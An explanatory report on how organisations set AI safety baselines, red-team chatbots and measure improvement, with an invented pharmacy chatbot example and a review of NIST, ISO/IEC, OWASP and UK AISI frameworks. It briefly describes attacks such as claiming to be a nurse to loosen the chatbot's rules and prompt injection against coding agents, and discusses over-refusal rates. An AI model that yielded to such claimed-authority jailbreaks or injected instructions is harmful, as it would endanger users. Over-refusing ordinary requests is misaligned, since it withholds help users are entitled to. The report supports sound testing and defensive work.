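# Frameworks for Setting AI Safety Baselines and Measuring Improvement After Red Teaming

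## How red teaming, policy changes and safety measurement fit together

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, by hand or by program, to find its failures before others do. Companies that build or run such systems usually respond by changing the written rules on what the system may do, the model's training or instructions, or the filters and account controls around it. To show that the change worked, they need a baseline, which is a measurement of a fixed version of the system before the change, and a comparable measurement afterwards. Regulators, standards bodies and industry groups have published frameworks for parts of this work, but understanding them requires a few definitions and some care about what counts as a measurement.

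### Where the practice came from

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was formally using the term by the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, with independent evaluators playing the attacker against classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed similar exercises for AI. These remained a specialist activity until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later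 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

Measurement matters more for AI than for ordinary software. An engineer can often fix a software flaw with a small code change, and a retest then shows whether the fix worked. Many AI flaws have no known fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. Computer security also has a few flaws that are hard to fix, such as Spectre in processors, and there the industry settles for making attacks harder. Most changes to a chatbot similarly aim to make a failure rarer or harder to cause, and the developer has to show by how much.

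### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that testers run on every system, or every version of one system, and score in the same way to get a rate. A red team, by contrast, changes its prompts as it learns. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, gives the example of testers who notice early on that prompts opening with "tell me a story about" tend to produce harmful content, and spend the rest of their time on that opening. This is a sensible way to search, but it makes the final tally useless for estimating how often the system produces harmful content.

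If a red team reports 40 harmful responses, that number depends on how long the testers worked, how skilled they were and where they looked. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one risk area because it was easy to exploit, so 35 of the 40 responses might be variants of a single weakness. The count also can't be converted into a failure rate, because the testers didn't draw their prompts from a defined pool. The list does establish that the system can fail in these ways, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call an "existence proof". Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* tells teams to make clear in their reports that specific examples don't measure how pervasive a harm is. Microsoft's own red team passes each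 issue to a separate measurement team, which assesses how much of a threat it poses.

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that red teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

A benchmark run with no harmful responses can be good evidence of safety, but only for failures that are common enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of 520 prompts that produce no harmful responses. That result is (0.995 ÷ 0.99)^520, or about 14 times, likelier if the true harm rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times likelier if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%. In the second comparison, one harmful response would have been stronger evidence for the higher rate than none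 was for the lower. Kaur also stresses that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as the model, so changing any of them can change the rate even if the model stays the same. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to keep them fixed.

### The cycle in six steps

The rest of this section uses an invented example in which a pharmacy chain's customer chatbot sometimes gives unsafe medical advice.

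1. State the requirement. The chain writes a rule that a reader could apply to any response: the chatbot must not recommend doses of prescription medicines, tell customers to stop or combine medicines, or suggest home treatment for symptoms that need urgent care. It must still answer ordinary questions about products and opening hours.
2. Take a baseline. Engineers freeze one exact combination of model version, instructions, filters and settings, which is the system under test. They send it 400 plainly worded questions that invite a forbidden answer, and 200 harmless ones. Reviewers find that 20 of the 400 responses break the rule and that the chatbot needlessly refused 6 of the 200 harmless requests.
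3. Attack. The red team discovers that the chatbot relaxes when a customer claims to be a nurse. It turns its best methods into a fixed attack set, with five forbidden goals and ten attempts at each, and runs the set on the frozen version. Of the 50 attempts, 24 succeed.
4. Change something. The engineers add an instruction that a claimed profession never justifies an exception, and they leave everything else alone.
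5. Test again. The same 400 questions now produce 8 violations, the 200 harmless requests produce 14 refusals, and 4 of the 50 attacks succeed. The red team then attacks afresh, because it wrote the fixed set against the old version.
6. Report. The chain publishes the counts for both versions, describes what it changed and says what the tests left out.

Some red teaming can come before the baseline. Microsoft recommends a first round of manual attacks before systematic measurement, because a team can't measure a harm that nobody has thought of. But the team has to run every test item on the old version before making the change. If the pharmacy's engineers overwrite the old instructions before building an attack set, they can measure how the new chatbot performs but not whether it improved.

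In practice, firms neglect the later steps. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it hard to add safeguards in response to findings, and that some skip this step because they are eager to deploy. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to verify that fixes do not introduce new problems, and regard red teaming without that follow-up as "merely a performative exercise". Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for anyone planning an exercise includes how the team will evaluate whether a mitigation works.

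### The rates and how to compute them

The violating response rate measures how often the system breaks the stated policy:

violating response rate = responses that break the policy ÷ all responses judged

For the pharmacy, it falls from 5% (20 of 400) to 2% (8 of 400). Some developers publish the complement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a harmless response rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that did not facilitate the harm.

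A chatbot that refused every request would have a violating response rate of zero, so a second figure has to stand beside it:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests sent

The pharmacy's improvement came with a rise in over-refusal from 3% to 7%. This trade-off is common but not inevitable. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions. The over-refusal rate averaged 11.9% and had no significant correlation with the violation rate, so the models with the fewest violations were not simply refusing everything.

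Refusal also needs a definition. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a program to compare the opening of each response with a dictionary of stock refusals, and counts any close match as a refusal regardless of what follows. This method is easy to run and repeat, but it also counts responses that begin with an apology and then help. With harmful requests, the opposite mistake is to treat a response as safe because it begins with a refusal. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on making an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many responses like this, which a count of refusals would have missed.

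The attack success rate has two common meanings:

attack success rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

attack success rate per goal = goals reached at least once ÷ all goals attempted

The pharmacy's fixed attack set shows how far apart they can lie.

| What the attacker wants from the chatbot | Successes in 10 attempts, before | Successes in 10 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|
| A dose of a prescription painkiller | 9 | 1 |
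| Advice to stop blood-pressure tablets | 8 | 1 |
| Approval for combining two medicines that interact | 6 | 1 |
| A home treatment for chest pain | 1 | 1 |
| Advice to take leftover antibiotics | 0 | 0 |
| **Attack success rate per attempt** | **24 of 50 (48%)** | **4 of 50 (8%)** |
| **Attack success rate per goal** | **4 of 5 (80%)** | **4 of 5 (80%)** |

The chain could truthfully report that attack success per attempt had dropped by five-sixths, while a critic who measured success within ten attempts would be right to say it had not changed. The per-attempt figure is closer to what happens when someone tries once and gives up.

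Ofcom defines the success rate as a proportion of all prompts, but Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published rates are generally per goal, so readers cannot assume either meaning. A per-goal rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1% and k = 392, the chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because it was the number of responses per goal behind one published success rate of 0.89. The study compared that rate with 0.31 for a rival method that got only one response per goal, so the comparison could not support its conclusion that its own method was more effective.

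These rates all depend on the judge, the person or model that labels each response. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. The measured failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss failures in one system and raise false alarms in the other. A new version of a chatbot may well phrase its answers differently, so the pharmacy should check its judge against careful human labels on responses from both versions.

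### What each kind of policy change leaves measurable

Changing the written rules can change the measured violation rate even when the system stays the same. If the pharmacy chain decides that naming a maximum daily dose also counts as a violation, the same 400 stored responses might contain 32 violations instead of 20, raising the rate from 5% to 8%. The chain can measure the rule's effect on the labels by judging one set of responses under both versions of the rules. To learn whether the chatbot itself has improved, it must judge old and new responses under the same version. Anthropic's system card, for example, reports that the company replaced its test for influence operations with one that counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, and cautions that results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the evaluations.

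To test a change to model behaviour, whether made through retraining or new instructions, evaluators can send identical prompts to both versions and compare the responses. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 approximate this comparison. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. On the company's consumer site, with its system prompt, the figure was 99.53%, while over-refusal rose from 0% to 0.34%. In June 2026 Anthropic had largely dealt with regressions on suicide and self-harm in earlier models by updating the system prompt. But new instructions can affect answers on any subject. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* warns that nobody can predict the outcome of such a change without testing, and that red teams have to repeat their exercises after one. The pharmacy's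 new line about claimed professions could make the chatbot curt with real nurses or change how it talks about sunscreen, so the retest has to cover far more than the failure that prompted the change.

Testers can switch a surrounding control, such as an output filter, on and off without changing the model. CSET suggests always including an unguarded version when testing a guardrail. Anthropic reports results with and without a guardrail for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. An automated attacker from the testing company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without probes that look for injected instructions, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 31 scenarios at least once. With the probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 18 scenarios. The probes cut the success rate per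 attempt by 78% but the number of broken scenarios by only 42%.

Account controls are harder to measure. If the pharmacy suspends customers after three suspicious questions, a test that sends each prompt from a fresh account will show no difference. The testers would have to let one simulated customer keep trying and record how far that customer gets before the suspension.

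## What each published framework asks for

None of the main published frameworks both covers all six steps of the cycle and sets a target failure rate. They leave each organisation to decide what rate is acceptable, and following them is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. They differ mostly in how much detail they give on attacking a system and retesting it after a change.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's central part, *AI RMF Core* (NIST, 2023), lists outcomes for organisations that build or use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), which NIST calls the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, adapts the framework to generative AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation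 manages its AI, and the 42119 series, on how to test AI systems. Part 2 of that series, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), is an overview of testing. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has the most detailed advice on attacks.

Three newer documents deal with measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published its *Best Practice* for automated evaluation in July. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced another draft, AI 200-2, in August.

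| Document | Baseline | Adversarial test | Retest after a change | Numerical target | Reporting | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Choose metrics, starting with the most significant risks | Evaluate security and resilience, by any method | Reassess controls regularly | None; the organisation sets its own tolerance | Document results and whatever goes unmeasured | Voluntary |
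| AI 600-1, by Autio and colleagues | Check a model's benchmark results before building on it | Red teaming is a suggested action | Verify that fine-tuning hasn't weakened safeguards | None; the organisation sets minimum thresholds | Document results and incidents | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "Shall" decide what to measure and how | Not specified | "Shall" review whether a correction worked | None; the organisation sets objectives | Internal records, audits and management reviews | Voluntary; auditors can certify against it |
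| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Choose tests according to risk | Part 7, still in development | Test plan covers retesting | None; the test plan sets completion criteria | Standard test documents | Voluntary |
| OWASP guide | Compare with previous versions | Detailed list of techniques | "Re-test after implementing fixes" | None; stakeholders agree thresholds | Evidence, severity and a recommended fix for each finding | Voluntary |
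| NIST AI 800-2 | How to choose and run benchmarks | Not its subject | Not its subject, though the methods carry over | None | One of its three sections | Voluntary draft |
| NIST AI 200-2 | The organisation designs its own assessment | Optional | Optional | None | Data on the concepts the organisation chose | Voluntary draft |
| International Network document | Score every version in the same way | Excluded | Record each change to the test | None | State objectives; interpretation excluded | Voluntary |

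### How binding the wording is

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An organisation that claims to conform to a standard has to meet every requirement in it but can depart from the recommendations. The requirements bind only those who have chosen to adopt the standard or have promised someone else that they will.

Those promises can make red teaming a contractual duty, however the general frameworks word their guidance. OWASP gives the example of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against certain copyright claims. In return, start-ups "are required to conduct Red Teaming exercises". The EU's AI Act and a few US state laws also impose binding duties.

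NIST's risk framework describes finished states rather than giving commands. For instance, the first Measure outcome is that "appropriate methods and metrics are identified and applied", but NIST doesn't specify who should do this or by when. NIST adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a set order. An organisation can therefore truthfully claim to follow the framework after doing very little of what it describes.

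OWASP's "must" is weaker than ISO's "shall", though it sounds as firm. OWASP writes that each red-team engagement "must have clearly articulated objectives", but the same guide lets readers select and adapt whichever items suit them. When it announced the guide, OWASP (2025) again encouraged users to adapt its checklists and frameworks. No one audits compliance, so "must" here is a strong recommendation. The International Network mostly uses "should".

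If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example never checked whether its new instruction worked, an auditor certifying it against ISO/IEC 42001 could record a failure to conform. Checking is only a recommendation in the NIST framework and the OWASP guide, so a chain that had adopted either one would face no consequences unless a customer or regulator had required it to follow that recommendation.

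### NIST's risk framework and the Generative AI Profile

The NIST framework has four functions. Govern covers responsibilities and policies, Map covers the setting where people will use the system and the risks that arise there, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers how the organisation responds to the results. Most of a before-and-after comparison falls under Measure and Manage.

NIST's *Measure*, a page in the online playbook that accompanies the framework, says that an organisation should start by measuring the most significant risks identified under Map, and should document any risk that it will not or cannot measure. The pharmacy chain would test for dangerous medical advice before rude replies. It would also write down that its 400 test questions can't show whether customers act on bad advice. Published safety results often lack this sort of note, though adding one takes almost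 no effort.

Other Measure outcomes call for evaluating the system's safety, security and resilience, and for regularly reassessing whether the metrics are suitable and the existing controls effective. One outcome concerns measurable improvements or declines in performance, for which NIST expects evidence from consultation with affected people and data from the field. Those sources are valuable, but they can't isolate the effect of a single change as running identical prompts before and after it can. If complaints about the pharmacy's chatbot halved after the new instruction, it might be because fewer people were using it.

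Under Manage, the organisation decides whether development or deployment should go ahead, ranks the risks it has measured and plans a response to the serious ones. It can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. It then documents whatever risk remains and keeps monitoring the system in use. NIST says that it does not prescribe risk tolerance, so the chain could decide that 8 violations in 400 answers were tolerable, record its reasons and stay within the framework. It could have decided the same about the original 20.

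The Generative AI Profile is more specific. Under the framework's outcomes, it suggests actions such as red teaming to test resistance to prompt injection and other attacks, verifying that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) does not compromise safety and security controls, and setting minimum performance thresholds to use in deciding whether to deploy. These actions address most of the cycle, but they appear under different headings and the user has to connect them. An organisation could follow the suggestions and still not know whether fine-tuning had made its system safer, for example if it red-teamed the system before fine-tuning and checked the safeguards afterwards with different prompts.

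NIST's Profile also suggests looking at a model's baseline performance on benchmarks when choosing which model to fine-tune or connect to a document store. Those results help the pharmacy pick a supplier, but they don't measure the chatbot it then builds with its own instructions and filters.

The Profile, as quoted by OWASP, says that the quality of red-team results depends on "the background and expertise of the AI Red Team itself", and that teams should know both the subject and the social setting in which people will use the system. In a retest, if pharmacists attacked the old chatbot and software engineers attack the new one, a drop in successful attacks may be due to the change of team.

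NIST is revising the framework and marks version 1.0 as "being updated". It will update its playbook after the framework. An organisation that cites the framework in a contract should therefore name the version.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. The standard follows plan-do-check-act, a cycle that ISO also uses in its standards for quality and information security.

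For the pharmacy chain, the cycle might run as follows.

- **Plan.** The chain assesses the risks of the chatbot and sets an objective, such as fewer answers that recommend prescription doses. Objectives have to be measurable if practicable.
- **Do.** It runs the chatbot with the controls it has chosen and keeps records.
- **Check.** It measures the violating response rate, has someone audit the process and puts the results before senior managers.
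- **Act.** It corrects what went wrong, looks for the cause and reviews whether the correction worked.

Several of these are "shall" requirements. The organisation shall determine what it needs to measure, how and when. After a failure to conform, it shall take any action needed and review how effective it was. This is the strongest wording on retesting of any framework here. Under it, the chain could not close the issue as soon as an engineer had edited the instructions.

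The weakness is that the chain chooses how to measure effectiveness. It could run 400 questions and 50 attacks on both versions, or it could ask the engineer and look at ten conversations. An auditor might well object to the second method, but the standard contains no sample size, attack method or maximum failure rate to judge it against. The standard does have a control on verification and validation, under which an organisation defines and documents its own measures and its own criteria for using them.

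A certificate means that an auditor found that a company's management system conforms to the standard, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how the company's chatbot behaves. Two pharmacy chains could both be certified even if one's chatbot broke a medical-advice rule in 2% of answers and the other's broke the same rule in 20%, provided that each chain had set objectives, measured against them and acted on the results. The certificate is still useful because a company with no process is unlikely to notice the 20% failure rate. But a buyer who wants to know how a chatbot behaves also needs the test results.

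### The ISO/IEC 42119 testing series

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers test results. ISO and IEC published Part 2 in November 2025 as a Technical Specification, which they use for fields that are still developing. Part 2 applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. Two of those standards, on test processes and test documentation, are normative references, meaning that some or all of their content counts as requirements of Part 2.

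The method is risk-based, so a tester identifies what could go wrong with the system and then selects kinds of tests to match. Part 2 adds categories that ordinary software doesn't need, including tests of data quality and of the AI model itself. An "informative" annex, which explains but doesn't impose requirements, contains a worked risk assessment. Someone testing the pharmacy's chatbot would get templates for writing up the work and a procedure for deciding that dangerous medical advice deserves more testing than errors about opening hours.

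The older software standards also distinguish retesting from regression testing. Retesting checks whether a modification removed the fault that prompted it, while regression testing looks for new failures in parts that nobody meant to change. The pharmacy was retesting when it reran its 50 attacks, and the 200 harmless requests were a regression test. A 29119 test plan has a place for both and for completion criteria, which state when testing can stop.

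However, these terms carry an assumption from conventional software, where a retest usually checks whether a fault is gone. After the pharmacy's change, 4 of the 50 attacks still worked, down from 24. A pass-or-fail record would show "not fixed" and leave out that reduction. The chain can avoid this by writing its completion criteria as rates, but it has to think of doing so itself.

Part 7 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* will deal directly with red teaming. Its planned scope includes choosing attack vectors, planning and running an exercise, reporting the findings and fitting red teaming into the life of a system. The project has been at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, since 15 April 2025. In late August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item on its *Artificial intelligence* project page. A published document such as Part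 2 is at stage 60.60, so Part 7 has several stages to go.

The scope describes Part 7 as "guidance" and does not mention requirements. If the final text keeps that wording, its provisions will use "should", and organisations will not be able to certify against them.

Part 8 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* may matter more for before-and-after claims. It covers systems that generate text from a text prompt, as most chatbots do. According to its abstract, it will provide "requirements and guidance" on assessing the quality of these systems, including their safety, with red teaming among the methods. It will also provide methods for analysing and interpreting results, which most other documents don't cover. A working group had prepared a draft by June 2026, but the project was also at stage 20.00. Since Part 8 builds on Part 7, a delay to Part 7 could also delay Part 8.

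### OWASP's guide and manual

OWASP's guide is available now and covers attacks in far more detail than the general frameworks. It divides the work into four phases. Testers examine the model on its own, then its guardrails and data sources, then the wider system with its suppliers and infrastructure, and finally what happens when people and other software use it. This order helps locate a failure. If the pharmacy's model recommends doses when tested alone but the output filter blocks them, the chain knows that its safety depends on the filter and that it should retest whenever the filter changes.

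In one case from the guide, a team asked a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot about legal blood alcohol limits in both Japanese and English. When asked in English, the chatbot answered according to the law of English-speaking countries, which was wrong for its users. A baseline test in Japanese alone would have missed this error. If the team had then added English at the retest, the chatbot would have appeared to get worse even if it hadn't changed.

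The OWASP guide says that red teaming "is not a one-time event" and that teams should "re-test after implementing fixes". OWASP also suggests comparing responses with those of previous versions to look for "improvements or regressions in performance and safety", and recommends automated tests in the development pipeline that run whenever engineers change the system. Defensive teams usually make the repairs, so somebody has to pass them the red team's findings and return the repaired system to the red team for retesting.

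OWASP recommends using statistical thresholds and continuous monitoring to set targets. Legal, risk and security staff should agree on the thresholds together, but OWASP doesn't say what they should be. In a traditional exercise, success is clear because the attacker either obtains the administrator's password or doesn't. A generative model's responses vary, so if it is right a little over 90% of the time, a tester can struggle to tell its ordinary errors from damage done by an attacker.

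For reporting, the guide offers four severity levels. Critical findings need immediate attention, high ones a rapid response, medium ones planned repairs and low ones tracking. Each finding includes the test case, the evidence, an assessment of its impact and recommendations for fixing it. The levels work well for deciding what to repair first but less well for showing progress, since a team can reclassify a finding from high to medium without changing the system.

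OWASP also lists measures of success for a red-teaming programme, including its vulnerability discovery rate and the effectiveness of remediation. The discovery rate, like any count of findings, depends heavily on the testers. Remediation effectiveness seems closer to what a company wants to show, but it depends on what is counted. The pharmacy would find a large improvement if it counted attempts and none if it counted goals. Any team that reports remediation effectiveness should therefore print the formula next to it.

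OWASP's later *AI security testing* describes a systematic approach that ends with assessing the remaining risk and an instruction to "retest the system post-remediation". OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page now lists a GenAI Red Teaming Manual with an eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes phases running from planning to remediation. Evaluation uses attack success rate and pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which corresponds to the per-goal rate. After the exercise, successful attacks become regression tests in the development pipeline.

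That last step would fill a gap in the 2025 guide, where "re-test" could mean repeating the old attacks, inventing new ones or both. NeuralTrust sell AI security products and helped write the manual, so their praise for it is weak evidence of its quality, but their description of its contents is specific enough to be useful. OWASP released the manual for public comment in mid-2026, so details may change.

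Government bodies have published red-teaming guides too. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers exercises before and after a system's release.

### The newer measurement documents

Red-teaming guides are strong on finding failures but weaker on turning them into comparable rates. The documents from 2026 give detailed advice on measurement and little or none on how to attack a system.

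NIST AI 800-2 is a draft from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI models. It has three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Its main audience is technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI and at outside evaluators, and its stated aim is "voluntary adoption". NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The draft focuses on model capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

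The three stages would improve steps 2 and 5 for the pharmacy chain. It would write down what its 400 questions are meant to measure, document how it runs them, and report the result in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The stages would not help it discover that the chatbot is less strict when a customer claims to be a nurse.

The International Network, whose earlier name referred to AI safety institutes, built its document on the NIST draft. The document is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have made. Its most useful passage for before-and-after comparisons separates how a system produces answers from how evaluators score them. The Network writes that scoring "should always be comparable", with the same criteria and graders for every model or version. The conditions in which the system produces answers can vary with the purpose. An evaluator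 measuring the effect of a particular prompt should hold it constant, but one measuring the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to each model.

The pharmacy's retest uses both approaches, first with identical questions and then with a new attack. The International Network also wants evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators who revise the test should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A reader could then tell whether a rate fell because the chatbot improved or because someone rewrote the scoring instructions.

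The International Network uses "baseline" differently in this document, mainly to mean an outside point of comparison, such as how well people perform the same task. This helps readers judge whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. Someone who asks a testing company for "a baseline" may therefore receive a comparison with human experts but not with the previous version of the system.

The document is limited mainly by what it excludes. It leaves out "safeguard or 'red-team testing'", including automated forms such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also leaves out the interpretation of results and evaluations of propensity, meaning how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, which is what a violating response rate measures. Strictly, nothing in the pharmacy's cycle falls within the document's scope, although its advice on consistent scoring and record-keeping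 can still be used there. An evaluator who followed it would have comparable figures of 5% and 2% but no guidance on whether the difference was real. NIST AI 800-3, a separate document, addresses part of that question by proposing statistical models for expressing the uncertainty in benchmark results.

NIST AI 200-2 is more ambitious but less specific. It sets out a four-stage method for designing a test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assessment to suit an organisation's own objectives. The assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the pharmacy, an Event might be a day of simulated customer conversations, and a Tool might be the program that records and labels them. The results would provide data for a Block on unsafe advice.

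Tailoring is attractive because NIST wants to assess real-world impact, and an organisation can learn only so much about that from a fixed set of questions. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from ANSI, the private body that coordinates US standards, presents the framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". But tailoring also makes results harder to compare. If two pharmacy chains each design their own assessment, each can follow its own progress, but neither can say whose chatbot is safer. A chain that redesigns its assessment after changing the chatbot also can't compare the new results with its old ones.

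Both NIST documents still appear to be drafts, and neither will be binding even when final. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and the International Network's July document linked to the initial public draft. Comments on AI 200-2 closed on 6 October 2026.

### Whether any one document covers the whole cycle

The OWASP guide comes closest. The pharmacy's red team could use it to set the scope, attack the chatbot, report what it found and insist on a retest, but the guide has no firm instruction to take a baseline. Its quick-start list has eight steps, from defining objectives to continuous improvement, and none of them is to measure the system before anyone changes it. A team that followed the list exactly could reach the retest without earlier results to compare it with.

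ISO/IEC 42001 would require the chain to complete the cycle but let it choose the attacks and measurements. Part 8 of the 42119 series might eventually combine requirements, red teaming and interpretation. Its published abstract does not mention numerical targets, which ISO management and testing standards generally leave to the user.

Standards have good reason to leave out maximum failure rates. If a standard capped failures at 5% without specifying the test, the pharmacy's changed chatbot would pass on plain questions, with a 2% failure rate, but not under attack, with an 8% rate. A sensible cap would also depend on the harm, since one wrong answer in fifty about chest pain is far more serious than one in fifty about sunscreen. MLCommons, an industry consortium, can attach grades to its AILuminate benchmark because it controls both the prompts and the scoring.

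But an organisation that sets its own number can choose it after seeing the results. A chain that measured 2% could claim that its limit had always been 3%. The Generative AI Profile suggests minimum thresholds for deployment, which guard against this only if the chain sets them beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards also make stating the requirement the first step.

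A buyer can close some of these gaps by contract. If the pharmacy chain only requires its chatbot supplier to "follow the NIST framework", it gets little it can enforce, because NIST wrote the framework as a set of outcomes to adapt. A more useful clause would require the supplier to run the same 400 questions and 50 attacks on the old and new versions, use the same judge for both, and not release a version that breaks the medical-advice rule more than eight times in the 400 questions. The frameworks support every part of this clause except the specific limit of eight violations.

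## Turning a policy into a requirement, a baseline and a pass mark

To make a limit of eight violations in 400 questions meaningful, the pharmacy chain has to decide what counts as a violation, which customers it has in mind, which version of the chatbot to use for comparison, and why the limit is eight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* set out an order for developers to make some of these decisions. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released them in February 2025 with a template of questions for developers to answer.

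### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps. To develop it, the Institute drew on its own tests of systems such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and consulted AI developers.

1. State the requirements. The developer writes down what its safeguards have to achieve, preferably naming the threat actors it is considering and the assumptions it is making.
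2. Plan the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep threat actors away from it altogether, and maintenance safeguards make sure that the other measures go on working.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red teaming of the whole set of safeguards or of single components, runs of existing datasets, and automated attacks. The Institute wants third parties either to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.
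4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were strong enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification, shows it to relevant outsiders for criticism and possibly publishes a redacted version.

The template turns these recommendations into specific questions. The Institute calls it lightweight and hopes it will standardise how developers carry out evaluations and present the results. A company that answered the same questions before and after a policy change would also have a record of any assumptions that had changed.

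The Principles cover misuse, where people deliberately seek harmful help. The pharmacy's chatbot mostly endangers customers who ask an honest question and believe the answer, so the chain has to widen its requirement to include them. It should also put a number in the requirement at step 1, before it sees the results at step 5. The AI Security Institute's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, covers how to choose metrics for safeguards and set thresholds on them for a given level of risk.

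### From a usage rule to a testable requirement

Most companies start with a usage policy written for users. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. The corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. This moves the duty from the user to the company, so if a user gets past the safeguards, the company has failed to meet its own requirement.

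No system could meet such a requirement literally, though, because someone with enough skill, money and time will usually get through. The threat actor and the assumptions therefore matter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the Institute's five steps to a hypothetical AI assistant. Its threat actor is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The paper counts something as a misuse attempt only if the novice works at it for more than two weeks.

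These details determine how to run the test and limit what a passing result means. The red team needs at least the novice's resources. If a novice could buy a jailbreak on a black market, testers without a budget would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Passing against this novice would give a company no evidence about whether its safeguards could stop a trained specialist or a well-funded criminal group.

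*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red teams should test against safety specifications for a particular product, with realistic threat models, before abstract ethical principles or social biases. This is sound advice for the pharmacy, because reviewers can usually agree on whether an answer recommended a dose but could argue for hours over whether it was "responsible". But a narrow requirement leaves out any harm its writers didn't list. If the chatbot gave vaguer safety warnings to customers who wrote poor English, tests against the chain's medical-advice requirement might never detect it.

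The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends defining in advance precisely what a test measures, stating what it leaves out and measuring any sub-components separately. Separate measurements are useful because a chatbot that reliably refuses to name doses can still be bad at spotting emergencies.

### Which system to use as the baseline

The chain could compare its new chatbot with the same model without safeguards (the chain's instructions and filters), with the version now deployed, or with some other reference. Suppose the bare model breaks the rule on 72 of the 400 questions, the deployed version on 20 and the new version on 8. The chain could then claim that its safeguards prevent 89% of the bare model's unsafe answers, or that its latest change prevented 60% of the deployed version's. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures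 the effect of the policy change.

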